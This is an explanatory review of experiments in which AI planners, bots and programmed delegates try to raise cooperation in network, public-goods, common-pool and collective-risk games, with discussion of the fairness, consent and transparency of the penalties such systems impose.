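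In a further eight groups, Shirado and Christakis used a single bot with five links. The bot dropped its links to defectors and linked to cooperators instead. It then offered those cooperators a chance to drop a defecting neighbor, and once they had none left, it introduced them to more cooperators. Cooperation was well above that in groups without bots. By the later rounds, more than half of the bot's actions were introductions, which had failed when bots offered them to everyone from the start.

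One bot among 16 people is far fewer than theory requires when bots can't change links. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) modeled bots placed at random in a fixed network of simulated people who imitate successful neighbors. With this game's payoffs and five neighbors each, their formula implies that bots must fill 37.5 percent of the network before it favors cooperation if they reward only cooperators, and 75 percent if they give nothing to anyone. Bots that give nothing help partly by leaving each person with fewer neighbors who aren't bots to pay for. Too many bots of either kind hinder cooperation, because they keep cooperators apart.

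Excluding defectors probably works only if enough people are already cooperating. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) had pairs of programs learn a prisoner's dilemma by trial and error. When both programs learned from scratch, being able to cut the link between them didn't lead them to cooperate. When one of them always cooperated, mutual cooperation emerged much more often if they could cut the link at every step. Shirado and Christakis's groups all started with many cooperators, so their results may not carry over to a group in which cooperation has already collapsed.

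### A planner trained on simulated players

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, used a planner that learned its own strategy. The planner, a neural network built at Google DeepMind, takes as input who is linked to whom and what everyone chose in the last round. It then suggests links to make or break, and the players accept or reject each suggestion.

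McKee and colleagues trained the planner on simulated players because a program that learns by trial and error needs far more games than people could play. Each simulated player's chance of cooperating depended on its own fixed tendency to cooperate, how many neighbors it had, and the number and share of them that were cooperating. Its chance of accepting a suggestion depended on whether the suggestion was to make or break a link and whether the other player had just cooperated. The researchers fitted these probabilities to the behavior of real people who had played without the trained planner.

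The researchers then trained 30 copies of the planner from different random starting points, each for up to 50 million simulated rounds. The reward combined how much money players had with a measure of how good the planner's suggestions were. The copies learned similar strategies, and the researchers chose one of the best copies for games with people.

Groups of 16 played 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be. On average, 69.5 percent of players cooperated in the first round.

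| Who suggested changes to the network | Groups | Cooperating in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fixed network) | 11 | 42.8% |
| A program that chose at random | 13 | 57.0% |
| A rule that clusters cooperators together | 11 | 61.2% |
| The trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Cooperation rose significantly over the game in groups with the trained planner and fell in the other three conditions. These groups also had relatively high earnings and little inequality.

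The clustering rule follows Shirado and Christakis's approach, first separating defectors from cooperators and then connecting cooperators with each other. Cooperation ended at 61.2 percent under this rule, while Shirado and Christakis's own bots had reached 79.4 percent by helping people drop defectors. But the games differed in length, and each person in Shirado and Christakis's game also had a bot neighbor that always cooperated. The trained planner did better than the clustering rule in the direct comparison, but that isn't enough to conclude that excluding defectors is generally the weaker method.

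### Conciliation or gradual exclusion?

The planner almost always suggested a link between two cooperators who didn't have one. It never suggested linking two defectors, and if two were already linked, it always suggested breaking the link. It suggested both making and breaking links between cooperators and defectors, and increasingly suggested breaking them as the rounds went on. The average defector received 1.4 suggestions per round to connect with a cooperator in the first four rounds, and 0.9 in the last four.

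In the planner's networks, cooperators ended up at the center with many neighbors, some of them defectors, and defectors ended up at the edge with few neighbors. Networks often develop this pattern of a cooperative center and an uncooperative edge when people can change their links, according to *Speaking of Opinions* (2026), a survey of models of opinion and influence. The planner's networks were unusual in that nearly all of the defectors' neighbors were cooperators.

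This helps explain why the planner succeeded where the bots that introduced people to cooperators had failed. Those bots only added links, which gave everyone more neighbors. Shirado and Christakis found that people become less likely to cooperate as their number of neighbors rises, and more likely to cooperate as the share of cooperators among those neighbors rises. A defector is therefore most likely to change behavior when their only neighbors are a few cooperators.

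McKee and colleagues call the strategy conciliatory, which fits the early rounds better than the late ones. To check that they had understood it, they wrote a much simpler "encouragement" rule that depends only on the round number and what the two players last did. The rule suggests cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8 percent of the time in the first round and 72.2 percent in the last. Someone who keeps defecting is tolerated at first but later loses links, and each cooperator who leaves costs them 10 cents a round.

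The simple rule worked about as well as the neural network in 14 new groups with 224 people in total. Two further experiments showed that the planner's success depended on which links it chose, not only on how many. Cooperation declined when a program matched the planner's number of links but ignored how people had behaved, and it fell steeply when another program created as many links as it could.

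A simple rule may also be more robust than a trained planner in unfamiliar conditions. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) trained a planner to divide shared resources on a simulated network rather than change its links. The planner did well on the networks it had trained on, but its results sometimes deteriorated on new networks over much longer periods. The researchers extracted a simpler rule from its behavior, based on how many links a player has and how rich the neighborhood is, and that rule held up better. No people took part, so this is only a reason to test simple rules alongside trained planners.

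### Why did defectors change their minds?

Under the planner, defectors never earned less than cooperators on average, so the usual explanation for why exclusion works can't fully explain the planner's success. In that explanation, defectors lose their cooperative neighbors, start earning less than cooperators, and therefore switch to cooperating.

The payoffs show how this can happen. A defector with four cooperating neighbors earns 40 cents a round. A cooperator with ten neighbors, eight of whom cooperate, receives 80 cents, pays 50 and keeps 30. Cooperators at the center were not earning more on average either, although the planner quickly links cooperators to each other, which might seem to give defectors better prospects if they start cooperating.

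McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness and a wish to conform probably played a part. That would fit experiments on conditional cooperators, since a defector at the edge of the network sees almost nobody else defecting. Money may still have mattered, because switching to cooperation costs the defector with four neighbors 20 cents a round but would cost someone with ten neighbors 50 cents. By limiting how many neighbors defectors had, the planner made it cheaper for them to conform.

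Neither set of experiments can show whether people would have kept cooperating without help, because the programs stayed until the end of the game.

### Who can refuse a suggestion?

Participants could reject any suggestion without a penalty, which McKee and colleagues present as a protection for players' autonomy. Players must have accepted many suggestions, since in several groups everyone ended up linked to everyone else. But a suggestion to cut a link affects two people, and only one of them may get to decide. In Shirado and Christakis's game, either person could end a link if offered the chance, and a player who lost every neighbor couldn't cooperate or defect until someone formed a new link with them. For the person being dropped, the suggestion works much like a sanction they can't refuse.

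Some suggestions also go against people's immediate interest. If Anna cooperates and accepts a link to a defector, she pays 5 cents a round and gets nothing back. If the defector later starts cooperating, Anna gains 5 cents a round, so she recovers her loss only once the defector has cooperated for as many rounds as they defected. Like the chatbot that urged people who were already giving their share to give more, the planner may be asking her to make a sacrifice for the group, and she should know that.

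The players in McKee and colleagues' study read detailed instructions and passed a test on the rules, but they may not have known the planner's aim or that it treated cooperators and defectors differently. The researchers propose that a language model could explain the planner's policy to a group, which suggests that these players received no such explanation. They therefore had less chance to judge the pattern of suggestions than each suggestion separately. The planner chose which possible changes people would consider, even though none of its suggestions needed to contain a false statement.

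In most of their groups with bots, Shirado and Christakis didn't tell people that bots were present. In another version, players knew which neighbors were bots and which suggestions came from them. The bots that helped people drop defectors were still effective, so that method didn't require secrecy. Players could also have guessed its aim fairly easily, because every suggestion was to drop someone who had just defected.

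Telling people about the conciliatory strategy might have more effect on how well it works. Cooperators might refuse to support defectors for the first few rounds. Defectors might exploit the period of patience, or they might start cooperating sooner if they knew how it ends. An experiment could test this by showing only some groups the encouragement rule before they play.

Players may not need a planner if they have enough information about each other. PsyPost's *cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks* describes an experiment in which cooperation was almost twice as high when people could see everyone's past actions as when they could see only those of their immediate connections. When they could also see all the links in the network, cooperators formed their own community and left defectors out. Gallo warns in the article that people could also separate by a more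 neutral trait, such as accent. A planner carries the same risk if its designers reward the wrong behavior, and people who see only the suggestions they receive would find this hard to notice.

Social platforms already influence who meets whom in this way. The news agency UPI (2022) reported that from 2015 to 2019, LinkedIn varied whether its People You May Know feature favored close or distant contacts for around 20 million users, without notifying them. LinkedIn wanted to learn which contacts help people find jobs, and distant ones helped more. Michael Zimmer, who directs a center for data ethics at Marquette University, said that some users may therefore have had better access to jobs than others. Karthik Rajkumar, a LinkedIn researcher who co-led the study, replied that everyone was better off.

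Even if Rajkumar is right about outcomes, the question of consent remains open. Users could ignore any contact that LinkedIn suggested, but they couldn't object to a pattern they didn't know about or accept a suggestion they never received. The same is true of players who get suggestions from a planner in a cooperation game, except that the planner also suggests whom to drop.

McKee and colleagues recommend letting communities help steer such systems and perhaps letting people opt out entirely. The encouragement rule would make community steering practical, since a group could read a short table of probabilities and vote on it. Opting out would give less protection, because other players could still follow the planner's suggestions to cut ties with someone who had opted out.

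## Can an artificial planner penalize free-riders and keep people's consent?

A planner that hands out the group's money can stop paying a free-rider directly, whereas one that suggests links can only encourage other players to leave the free-rider. Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained two planners that hand out money, one to maximize what a group earns and one to win its votes. Both learned to penalize people who gave little and did better overall than the standard rules for dividing money. Neither needed to deceive anyone, but coercion is a greater worry because players had little choice about living under the penalties.

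### A pool that players have to refill

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used a common-pool game in which four players depended on a pool of 200 units. In each round, the planner decided how much of the pool each player received. Players kept as much of their share as they liked and returned the rest, and the planner added 1.4 units to the pool for every unit returned. The pool couldn't grow beyond 200 units, and it couldn't recover once it reached zero. Players earned money for the units they kept, and they didn't know in advance that games would last 40 rounds.

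If the planner divides a full pool equally, each player gets 50 units. The pool refills completely if each player returns about 71 percent, or 36 units, and keeps 14. The group can then keep 57 units every round. If all four keep everything in the first round, they share 200 units and the game ends.

Koster and colleagues first tried three simple rules, each with 40 groups. Under the equal rule, every unit that Anna returns adds 1.4 units to the pool, but she gets only a quarter of that, 0.35 units, in the next round. She therefore gains in the short run by keeping the unit, and nearly all groups under this rule emptied the pool.

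The proportional rule divides the pool according to what each player returned in the last round. As long as the pool is below its maximum, Anna gets back 1.4 units for each unit she returned, so she no longer gains at the others' expense by keeping more. But she can return only what she has received. If she returns half of her units each round, her allocation shrinks from 50 to 35 and then to 24.5. If she returns nothing even once, she receives nothing in the next round and is out for good, because the rule allocates nothing to a player who returns nothing, whether she refused or had nothing to return.

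A third rule, halfway between the other two, guaranteed a free-rider half of an equal share. That kept people out of the poverty trap but left a strong temptation to free-ride.

| How the planner divided the pool | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players | Inequality of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Halfway between equal and proportional | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
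| In proportion to the last returns | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| As the trained planner chose | 65% | 55% | just over 0.2 |

(Inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same. It is low under the first two rules mainly because nobody earned much. The 55 percent could also mean 55 percent of the games that lasted, but only as a share of all 40 games does it give a whole number.)

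### What the trained planner learned

To train the planner, Koster and colleagues recorded 537 games played under various rules and built neural networks that imitated the players. The planner, another neural network, then practiced on these imitations. Its reward was the total units players kept over the whole game, with no bonus for equality.

In 40 new groups of people, earnings were about 150 percent higher under the planner than under the proportional rule, the best simple rule. They were higher because more players were still taking part. The pool didn't last significantly longer under the planner.

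The planner was strict when the pool was low and generous when it was nearly full. It typically gave nothing to players who had failed to contribute for one to five rounds, then readmitted them with a larger offer, which Koster and colleagues interpret as an attempt to coax them back into cooperating. Its offers were a better predictor of players' later returns than players' past returns were of its offers, which fits that interpretation. Among the games that lasted, the groups that earned the most also tended to be the most equal.

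A later experiment tested whether the effect would persist once people knew the game. Eighty groups each played three games in a row. Half of the groups had a retrained planner and half had the proportional rule. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The groups under the proportional rule also read that the pool would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29 percent of each offer.

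The planner's groups earned more than groups under the proportional rule in the first game. By the third game, the planner's groups were earning even more, while earnings under the proportional rule had fallen. This is better evidence that the planner stabilizes cooperation than a single game could give, because people had plenty of time to learn how to exploit it. But as in the experiments on changing links, nobody tested whether cooperation would last without the planner.

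### A rule that people can read

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates the planner's main habit of sharing more equally as the pool fills:

share = w × equal share + (1 − w) × share proportional to the last round's returns

w = (pool / 200)^22

They chose the exponent 22 because it produced the highest earnings among the simulated players. It makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. With a gentler formula, readmitted players received too little to take a real part in the game. Suppose Anna returned nothing in the last round and the other three returned equal amounts:

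| Units in the pool | w | Anna receives | Each of the others receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15 | 58 |
| 150 | 0.002 | less than 0.1 | 50 |

In a test with 40 groups for each method, the rule's groups earned as much as the trained planner's groups and were more equal. Koster and colleagues then retrained the planner on more human data and repeated the comparison with 80 groups for each method. This time the planner's groups earned slightly more, but the rule's groups were still more equal.

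Players rated the rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging people to contribute than the planner, and they were more willing to play with it again. The comparison favored the rule, though, because its players had read how it would respond to the size of the pool and to their own returns, whereas the planner's players had read only that it aimed for everyone to make as much money as possible. People may therefore have liked having an explanation, or the more equal earnings, rather than the formula itself.

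An explanation matters for autonomy even if it accounts for the whole preference. If Anna knows the planner's rule and not just its goal, she can predict the penalty for keeping 30 units and decide whether to risk it. She can also object to a particular part of the rule, such as the exponent. If it were 2 instead of 22, she would still receive 21 units when the pool stood at 150, and a group could debate whether that leniency was worth the likely drawbacks.

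The explanation that players read was accurate but vague, and the short table above would have been more informative. They read that the manager would tend to give flowers (the game's name for the units) to everyone when there were "a lot" in the field. A player could easily think that 150 out of 200 is a lot, but at that level someone who returned nothing gets almost nothing.

Under the formula, Anna also can't restore her own allocation after a penalty, because she has nothing to return. Whether she receives units again depends on how much the other three return. Suppose she keeps all 50 units in the first round. If the others always return 71 percent of what they receive, the pool drops to 150 and stays there, so she is effectively excluded for good. If they return 80 percent, the pool recovers, and after one round with almost nothing she receives 11 units. If she kept everything each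 time, she would average about 21 units a round over the first ten rounds, while each of the others would keep about 11.

So the same rule can be harsh or easy to exploit, depending on how generous the other players are. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI-designed economic rules, warns that such rules may not withstand people who set out to exploit them. Publishing a rule makes exploiting it easier, although the players in these experiments knew roughly how the rule worked and it still performed well. A group that adopted the rule could guarantee every excluded player a few units after a set number of rounds, so that the player could rejoin by returning them.

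### A planner trained to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained the other, earlier planner to divide the pot in a public goods game in a way that players would vote for. Four players contributed to a pot that grew by 60 percent, as in the standard game, but in most groups one player, chosen at random, had 10 coins to spend each round and the other three had 2, 4, 6 or 8.

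The researchers compared the planner with three rules that represent different political ideas about fairness. Suppose the richer player gives 5 of 10 coins and the three poorer players, with 4 coins each, give everything. The 17 coins become 27.2, and the rules divide them as follows:

| Rule for dividing the pot | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 |
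| In proportion to coins given | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins given | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The equal rule leaves the usual temptation to free-ride. The second rule removes it, because everyone gets back 1.6 times what they gave, but it preserves the initial inequality. The third rewards contributions relative to means, which puts the richer player at a disadvantage. Even by giving all 10 coins, this player would get back only 8.8, so they do better to stop contributing, which shrinks the pot for everyone.

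As in the later study, the researchers trained the planner on neural networks that imitated people. They predicted each simulated player's vote from how much the player received relative to the coins it started with, because people's votes in pilot games had depended mostly on this.

Real groups then played ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted to play under again for money. The planner's rule won 66.2 percent of votes against equal division, 60.8 percent against payment in proportion to the number of coins each player gave, and 54.5 percent against payment in proportion to the fraction of their coins each player gave. When inequality was greatest, voters had no clear preference between the planner's rule and payment by fraction.

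The planner also won more votes than human referees. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players as referees for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In groups where the poorer players had 4 coins, 62.4 percent of voters preferred the planner. The human referees responded less to what players contributed, and in particular paid poorer players too little for giving most of what they had.

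The planner's rule resembled the third one in the table but had a stricter penalty. It paid people according to the fraction of their coins they gave, and it returned almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. Voters evidently didn't mind a planner that penalized free-riders. They may well have preferred it for that reason, though they voted on the whole rule, not the penalty alone.

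A planner trained on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings did worse than one trained on imitations of people. In unequal groups, the first planner paid mainly the three poorer players, who made up the majority. The richer player soon stopped contributing, everyone ended up worse off, and 57.2 percent of voters preferred the other planner. To win votes in this game, a planner had to keep the richer player contributing.

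### What does winning a vote justify?

The vote-winning planner has a stronger claim to consent than the one that maximized earnings, because players got to say what they wanted. Maximizing total earnings doesn't require distributing them equally. In the common-pool game, one player using the whole pool could take out the same 57 units a round as four players sharing it. The earnings-maximizing planner treated players fairly equally because this helped keep the pool full. The retrained planner produced higher earnings than the simple rule but also greater inequality, and players liked it less.

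A planner that maximizes votes has the opposite weakness, since it needs to please only a majority. In the vote counts that Koster, Balaguer and their coauthors published in 2022, about three-quarters of the poorer players in unequal groups preferred the planner's rule to payment in proportion to coins given, but only about one in five of the richer players did. When the alternative was payment in proportion to the fraction of their coins that players gave, about six in ten of the richer players favored the planner in the three most unequal settings. Whether the richer player is outvoted therefore depends on which alternative the researchers put to a vote.

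The vote gives an outvoted player some reason to accept the result, because they had an equal vote, had tried both rules and had received their extra coins by chance. But it doesn't show that the rule is fair to them, and it wouldn't justify paying them nothing just because the other three liked the idea. Someone who loses one vote can hope to win the next, but a rich player facing three poorer ones may lose every vote about how to divide the money.

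The experiment reduced this problem with a lottery. If three people voted for one rule and one for the other, the minority's rule still had a one-in-four chance of being used in the bonus rounds. Most real votes give the minority no such chance. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest building protections for minorities into the planner's objective.

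Voters also had less information than consent usually requires. They learned each rule by playing under it, without an explanation, and didn't know which one an AI had designed. They could judge the results well, but not how a rule would treat them in new situations. Tacchetti and colleagues describe training on votes as "only a limited version of democracy" because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. A planner trained to predict one group's votes might also be popular with a new group, but the new group hasn't consented to it until its own members vote.

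Koster and colleagues see such a planner as a way to find rules that people might like. Elected representatives, not the planner, would decide whether to put those rules into practice. The planner was deliberately given no memory, so its rule depends only on what players have and give in the current round. That helps because people can describe such a rule to each other and argue about it.

### Have machines punished real people?

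The DeepMind planners withheld money from real people, so the evidence about them is experimental, but research on bots that punish individual players is mostly simulated. Punishing is costly to the punisher, so people who cooperate may leave it to others, which *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) calls a second-order dilemma. Bots are appealing because they can keep paying the cost for as long as somebody funds them.

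In *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024), bots outside a simulated prisoner's dilemma could raise cooperation among the players, but the players' overall payoffs fell as the number of bots grew. The paper also warns that real people might get angry at a punishing bot and retaliate, which its simulated players couldn't do. Tacchetti and colleagues describe another simulation in which a planner learned to reward cooperation first and switched to penalizing defectors once cooperation had spread and the rewards had become expensive.

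How well such results apply to people depends on how the players are simulated. DeepMind's imitations of human players, trained on hundreds of human games, closely predicted how new groups would behave. Language models can be much less reliable stand-ins. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared them with people in a public goods game with punishment. The option to punish raised people's last-round contributions by about 12 tokens but produced no gain among the language models, whatever their size. A designer who tested a penalty only on those models would have wrongly concluded that penalties don't increase people's contributions.

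The closest experiment tested how people behave when they believe their partners are machines. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) had 1,988 Americans play 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each per round. Some believed that their partners were people, while others believed that all three were machines. All the players were human, so no machine punished anyone.

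In some of the groups Makovi and colleagues studied, players could pay 4 tokens to take 12 from another player, or to give another player 12. Either option raised contributions, but people still gave less when they thought they were playing with machines. The gap was between 2.4 and 4.0 tokens a round in the basic game, and it remained when players could only reward or only punish. When they could do both, there was no clear gap, with an estimate between −1.5 and 2.3 tokens.

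They suggest an explanation, formed only after seeing the data. With rewards alone, people who thought their partners were machines tended to cut their contributions after being well rewarded, as if testing how little they could give and still be rewarded. The possibility of punishment seems to have stopped this. Punishment was used in only 2 to 4 percent of opportunities, so the threat of it probably accounted for most of the effect.

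An artificial punisher might cost a group little if a rarely used threat is enough to deter free-riders. Each punishment in Makovi and colleagues' game destroyed 16 tokens, but an artificial agent can waste less by withholding money instead. Under DeepMind's simple rule, whatever a free-rider doesn't receive goes to the other players.

### When is an open penalty acceptable?

An openly announced penalty isn't manipulative, but DeepMind was only partly open about its planners. In the common-pool game, players knew that a "manager" controlled the pool, but that word could mean a person or a program. The trained planner's stated aim was that all players should make as much as possible. This could sound like a promise to each player, but the planner maximized the group's total. Both problems would be easy to fix without changing the penalties.

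Refusing without a large loss is much harder. A reciprocating partner that stops cooperating withholds only its own help, but this planner controls a pool that everyone depends on and helped to fill. If Anna keeps her units and the others return just enough to sustain the pool, she loses almost all her later income. Returning her units is then her only reasonable option, so the penalty is coercive even if it was clearly explained beforehand.

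People accept coercion from rules they consider legitimate, such as tax laws. A planner's legitimacy depends largely on whether people authorized it, can challenge its penalties and can leave.

One way to let people leave is to have players choose, in each round, between a group that allows rewards and punishments and one that doesn't. Researchers had used this design with human players before *Corrupted by Reasoning* tried it on language models. Someone who joins the first group has accepted its penalties in a way that Anna never accepted the manager's. Koster and colleagues note that people often opt in to games that let them penalize free-riders, so a right to leave need not empty the group. But a right to leave works only if those who leave also give up the benefits. A country that leaves a climate agreement still enjoys the climate that the others protect, so letting it leave freely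 lets it free-ride.

People need a way to challenge penalties because a planner has information only about what they did, not why. In the common-pool game, if a player ran out of time once, the program recorded whatever amount the slider showed. If that was zero, the proportional rule would have permanently excluded the player for being slow. Players who received less than one unit also had to return nothing, because the game accepted only whole units. A person reviewing these cases could quickly distinguish them from free-riding, but neither the trained planner nor the simple rule gave players a way to request a review.

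Authorization means that the people who will live under a penalty agree to it beforehand, knowing how it works, and can later change their minds. None of the groups in the common-pool game had that choice. Asking for authorization might also increase cooperation, since Koster and colleagues report that cooperation tends to rise when players can vote to exclude free-riders. A group could read DeepMind's simple rule in a minute, try it for a few rounds and vote on the exponent, but it could only vote on whether to trust the trained planner based on its goal and past results.

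## Do people cooperate more when an artificial delegate acts for them?

A planner applies its rules to everyone in the group, but a delegate binds only the person it plays for. People who play through delegates contribute in more rounds, but whether their groups do better is less clear. In a small experiment, groups of delegates reached a shared target more often than groups of people playing for themselves, while in a larger one they reached it less often. Game theorists have also designed a program that cooperates for its users only if everyone lets it decide for them. This removes much of the temptation to free-ride, but the test described below used language models as players instead of people.

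### Why deciding in advance might help

A delegate with a fixed strategy stops Anna from cutting her contributions after a disappointing round or in the last few rounds. Economists call this a commitment device because it prevents or penalizes a later change of mind.

Deciding in advance may also change what she decides. She chooses before anyone has let her down, so she isn't reacting in anger. She also has to think about the whole game at once, and giving nothing for ten rounds is much harder to excuse than holding back 2 units in one round.

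*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments by de Melo and colleagues in which people behaved more fairly when they acted through programmed agents. People who listed in advance what they would do in each situation behaved the same way, so the effect does not require a machine.

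Committing to a strategy through a delegate can stabilize contributions only if the strategy doesn't itself lead to a decline. The tables that Fischbacher and Gächter's participants filled in were also strategies chosen in advance, and delegates that followed the average table would reproduce the usual decline.

People might choose uncooperative delegates. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber found that people deciding how much to share with a stranger tended to pick human agents who would give the least, which let the people who picked them avoid the blame. But delegating to another person has helped groups coordinate in games where they have to reach a target.

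### Delegates in the collective-risk game

Fernández Domingos and colleagues first described their experiment in a 2021 paper. It used the standard six-player collective-risk game with a 90 percent risk, in which players start with 40 units each and the group needs 120. Most participants were university students in Brussels.

In one condition, each person chose one of five ready-made agents. Three gave a fixed amount every round (0, 2 or 4 units). A compensating agent gave only if the other five players had given a total of 10 units or less in the previous round, and a reciprocating agent gave only if they had given 10 or more. In another condition, people programmed an agent by setting its first contribution, a threshold, and what to give when the others' contributions were above, at or below it. The researchers also formed mixed groups of three people and three agents, using agents from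 groups that had succeeded in the programming condition.

| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Six ready-made agents | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Six agents that people had programmed | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 11 (69%) |

The improvement with delegates is promising but far from established. Across the two delegation conditions, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 groups in which people played directly. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The people who played directly took part in an earlier experiment, so the researchers didn't randomly assign participants to delegate or play directly.

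Among the ready-made agents, participants most often chose the one that always gave 2 and the compensating one. They were less likely to choose the agent that never gave, and more likely to choose the one that always gave 4, than a model based on how people play directly would predict. Most told Domingos and colleagues that they had wanted to give the group the best chance of success, not to earn the most themselves.

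Of the 48 people who programmed an agent, 31 percent had it give 2 every round and only 8 percent had it give nothing. Another 41 percent wrote compensating rules, which give more when others give less, the opposite of what a conditional cooperator does. Such rules can stop a decline in contributions, but Fernández Domingos and colleagues consider them mostly selfish because they leave contributing to others whenever others are willing to do it.

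The ready-made agents stopped giving once the group reached its target, so successful groups of them gave about 120 units, or 20 per person on average. But members could give very unequal amounts. If two members choose the agent that gives 4, two choose the one that gives 2, and two choose the one that gives nothing, the group reaches exactly 120 units in the last round, and its members keep 0, 20 and 40 units respectively. Earnings varied more in every condition with agents than among people playing directly.

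Most people who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that the unequal earnings may explain this. People who had programmed their own agent were more willing to delegate again. Many people also like to keep control when bargaining. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 44 percent of participants preferred an AI adviser they could overrule, and 19 percent preferred a delegate. However, only access to delegates significantly raised groups' joint gains.

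### Why mixed groups did no better

The mixed groups succeeded about as often as all-human groups, even though their agents came from successful groups. That fits the idea that commitment matters, because three of the six players were still free to react to each round. But it could also mean that a strategy that works in one group doesn't work in another. After the second round, people in successful mixed groups were more likely to give 4 units than people in successful all-human groups, but they were also more likely to give nothing.

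People in the mixed groups knew that some players were artificial but not which ones. Afterwards, 12 of the 15 people in failed groups believed that the humans had contributed more, but the agents had given very slightly more. In successful groups, 16 of 33 people believed this, although the agents had given about 8 percent more. Fernández Domingos and colleagues conclude that people wrongly expect artificial agents to be selfish. However, the samples are small, and people answered after learning the result, so those in failed groups may have been looking for someone to blame.

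### How programmed delegates miss a target

Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran a larger online test with 460 people in groups of four (*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, 2025). Each player had 40 units, and each group had ten rounds to raise 80. The risk was only 50 percent. In some groups, players could give 0, 2 or 4 units a round, and in others they could give any whole number from 0 to 4.

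In both versions, people either played directly or programmed an agent. To program one, they filled in a table stating what the agent should give in the first round and how it should respond to each average contribution by the others. They could also write a second set of responses and choose how full the pot had to be before the agent switched to those responses.

Delegation didn't help groups succeed. In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups with delegates reached the target, compared with 37 of the 44 groups playing directly. There was little difference among groups with three options, but among those with five, about half the groups with delegates succeeded, compared with 20 of the 22 playing directly.

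Yet the people who delegated were at least as generous. They gave something in more rounds, and with three options their groups gave significantly more in total, averaging 92 units against a target of 80. But their totals varied widely, so some groups fell short while others gave far more than needed. Only 16 of the 284 people who delegated programmed a constant contribution. The rest wrote rules that responded to the other players, and it is hard to predict how four such rules will interact.

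For example, suppose four people each program an agent to give 2 units at first, then 4 after a round in which the others gave nothing, and nothing after a round in which the others averaged 2 or 4. All four agents give 2 in the first round, then alternate between nothing and 4. After nine rounds the pot holds 72 units. The agents give nothing in the tenth and last round, so the group misses its 80-unit target by 8 units, although nobody meant to free-ride.

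People playing directly would see the 72 units and could each add 2. Someone using an agent could have told it to switch to giving 2 once the pot reached 70, but they would have had to work through the whole game first to foresee the problem.

The delegates' average contributions stayed almost level over the ten rounds, while many people playing directly gave a lot early on and gave less later. In that sense, delegation stabilized contributions. But steady contributions at slightly the wrong level do little to help a group reach a target, and giving less does no harm once the group is sure to reach it.

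An earlier simulation by Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, was more favorable to delegates. It modeled players who sometimes make mistakes, either in individual rounds or when setting up a delegate. Delegation led to more success as long as the chance of a mistake was below about 16 percent for players programming an agent, or 45 percent for players picking a ready-made one. But the simulated players respond only to the previous round, not the running total, so unlike real people, they can't rescue a group that is about to fall short.

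### What happened when people could revise

After the first game, the researchers had the same groups play a second, unannounced game. People with delegates could see how the others had programmed theirs and then reprogram their own. They gave more if their group had failed in the first game and less if it had succeeded. In the groups with three options, the average total fell from 92 units to 80, almost exactly the target, but many groups still fell short.

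By contrast, when people played directly, groups that had failed gave much less in the second game than groups that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who delegate stay calm after a failure, and conclude that delegation "seems fundamental" to sustaining cooperation in the long term.

That goes further than their evidence. Only seven of the groups playing directly had failed, which is too few to say much about how such groups react. Groups that played directly with five options did best in the experiment, with 91 percent succeeding in both games. People with delegates also had more information, because they could see each other's programs. The researchers acknowledge that people may be more forgiving when they can see that a low contributor's agent wasn't designed to free-ride. Showing people one another's intentions might therefore help even without delegates.

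### A program that cooperates only if everyone hands over

An ordinary delegate doesn't remove the temptation to free-ride. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a player earns more with a delegate that defects, whatever their partner does. A mediator can change this. In game theory, a mediator is a program that players may let choose their moves. Everyone can read its rule in advance, and the move it chooses for one player depends on who else is using it.

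Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, credit the idea to Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009). In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both hand over, but defects on behalf of a player who hands over alone. If Anna's partner is Ben, she earns:

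| Anna's choice | Ben hands over | Ben defects | Ben cooperates on his own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate on her own | 0 | 0 | 2 |

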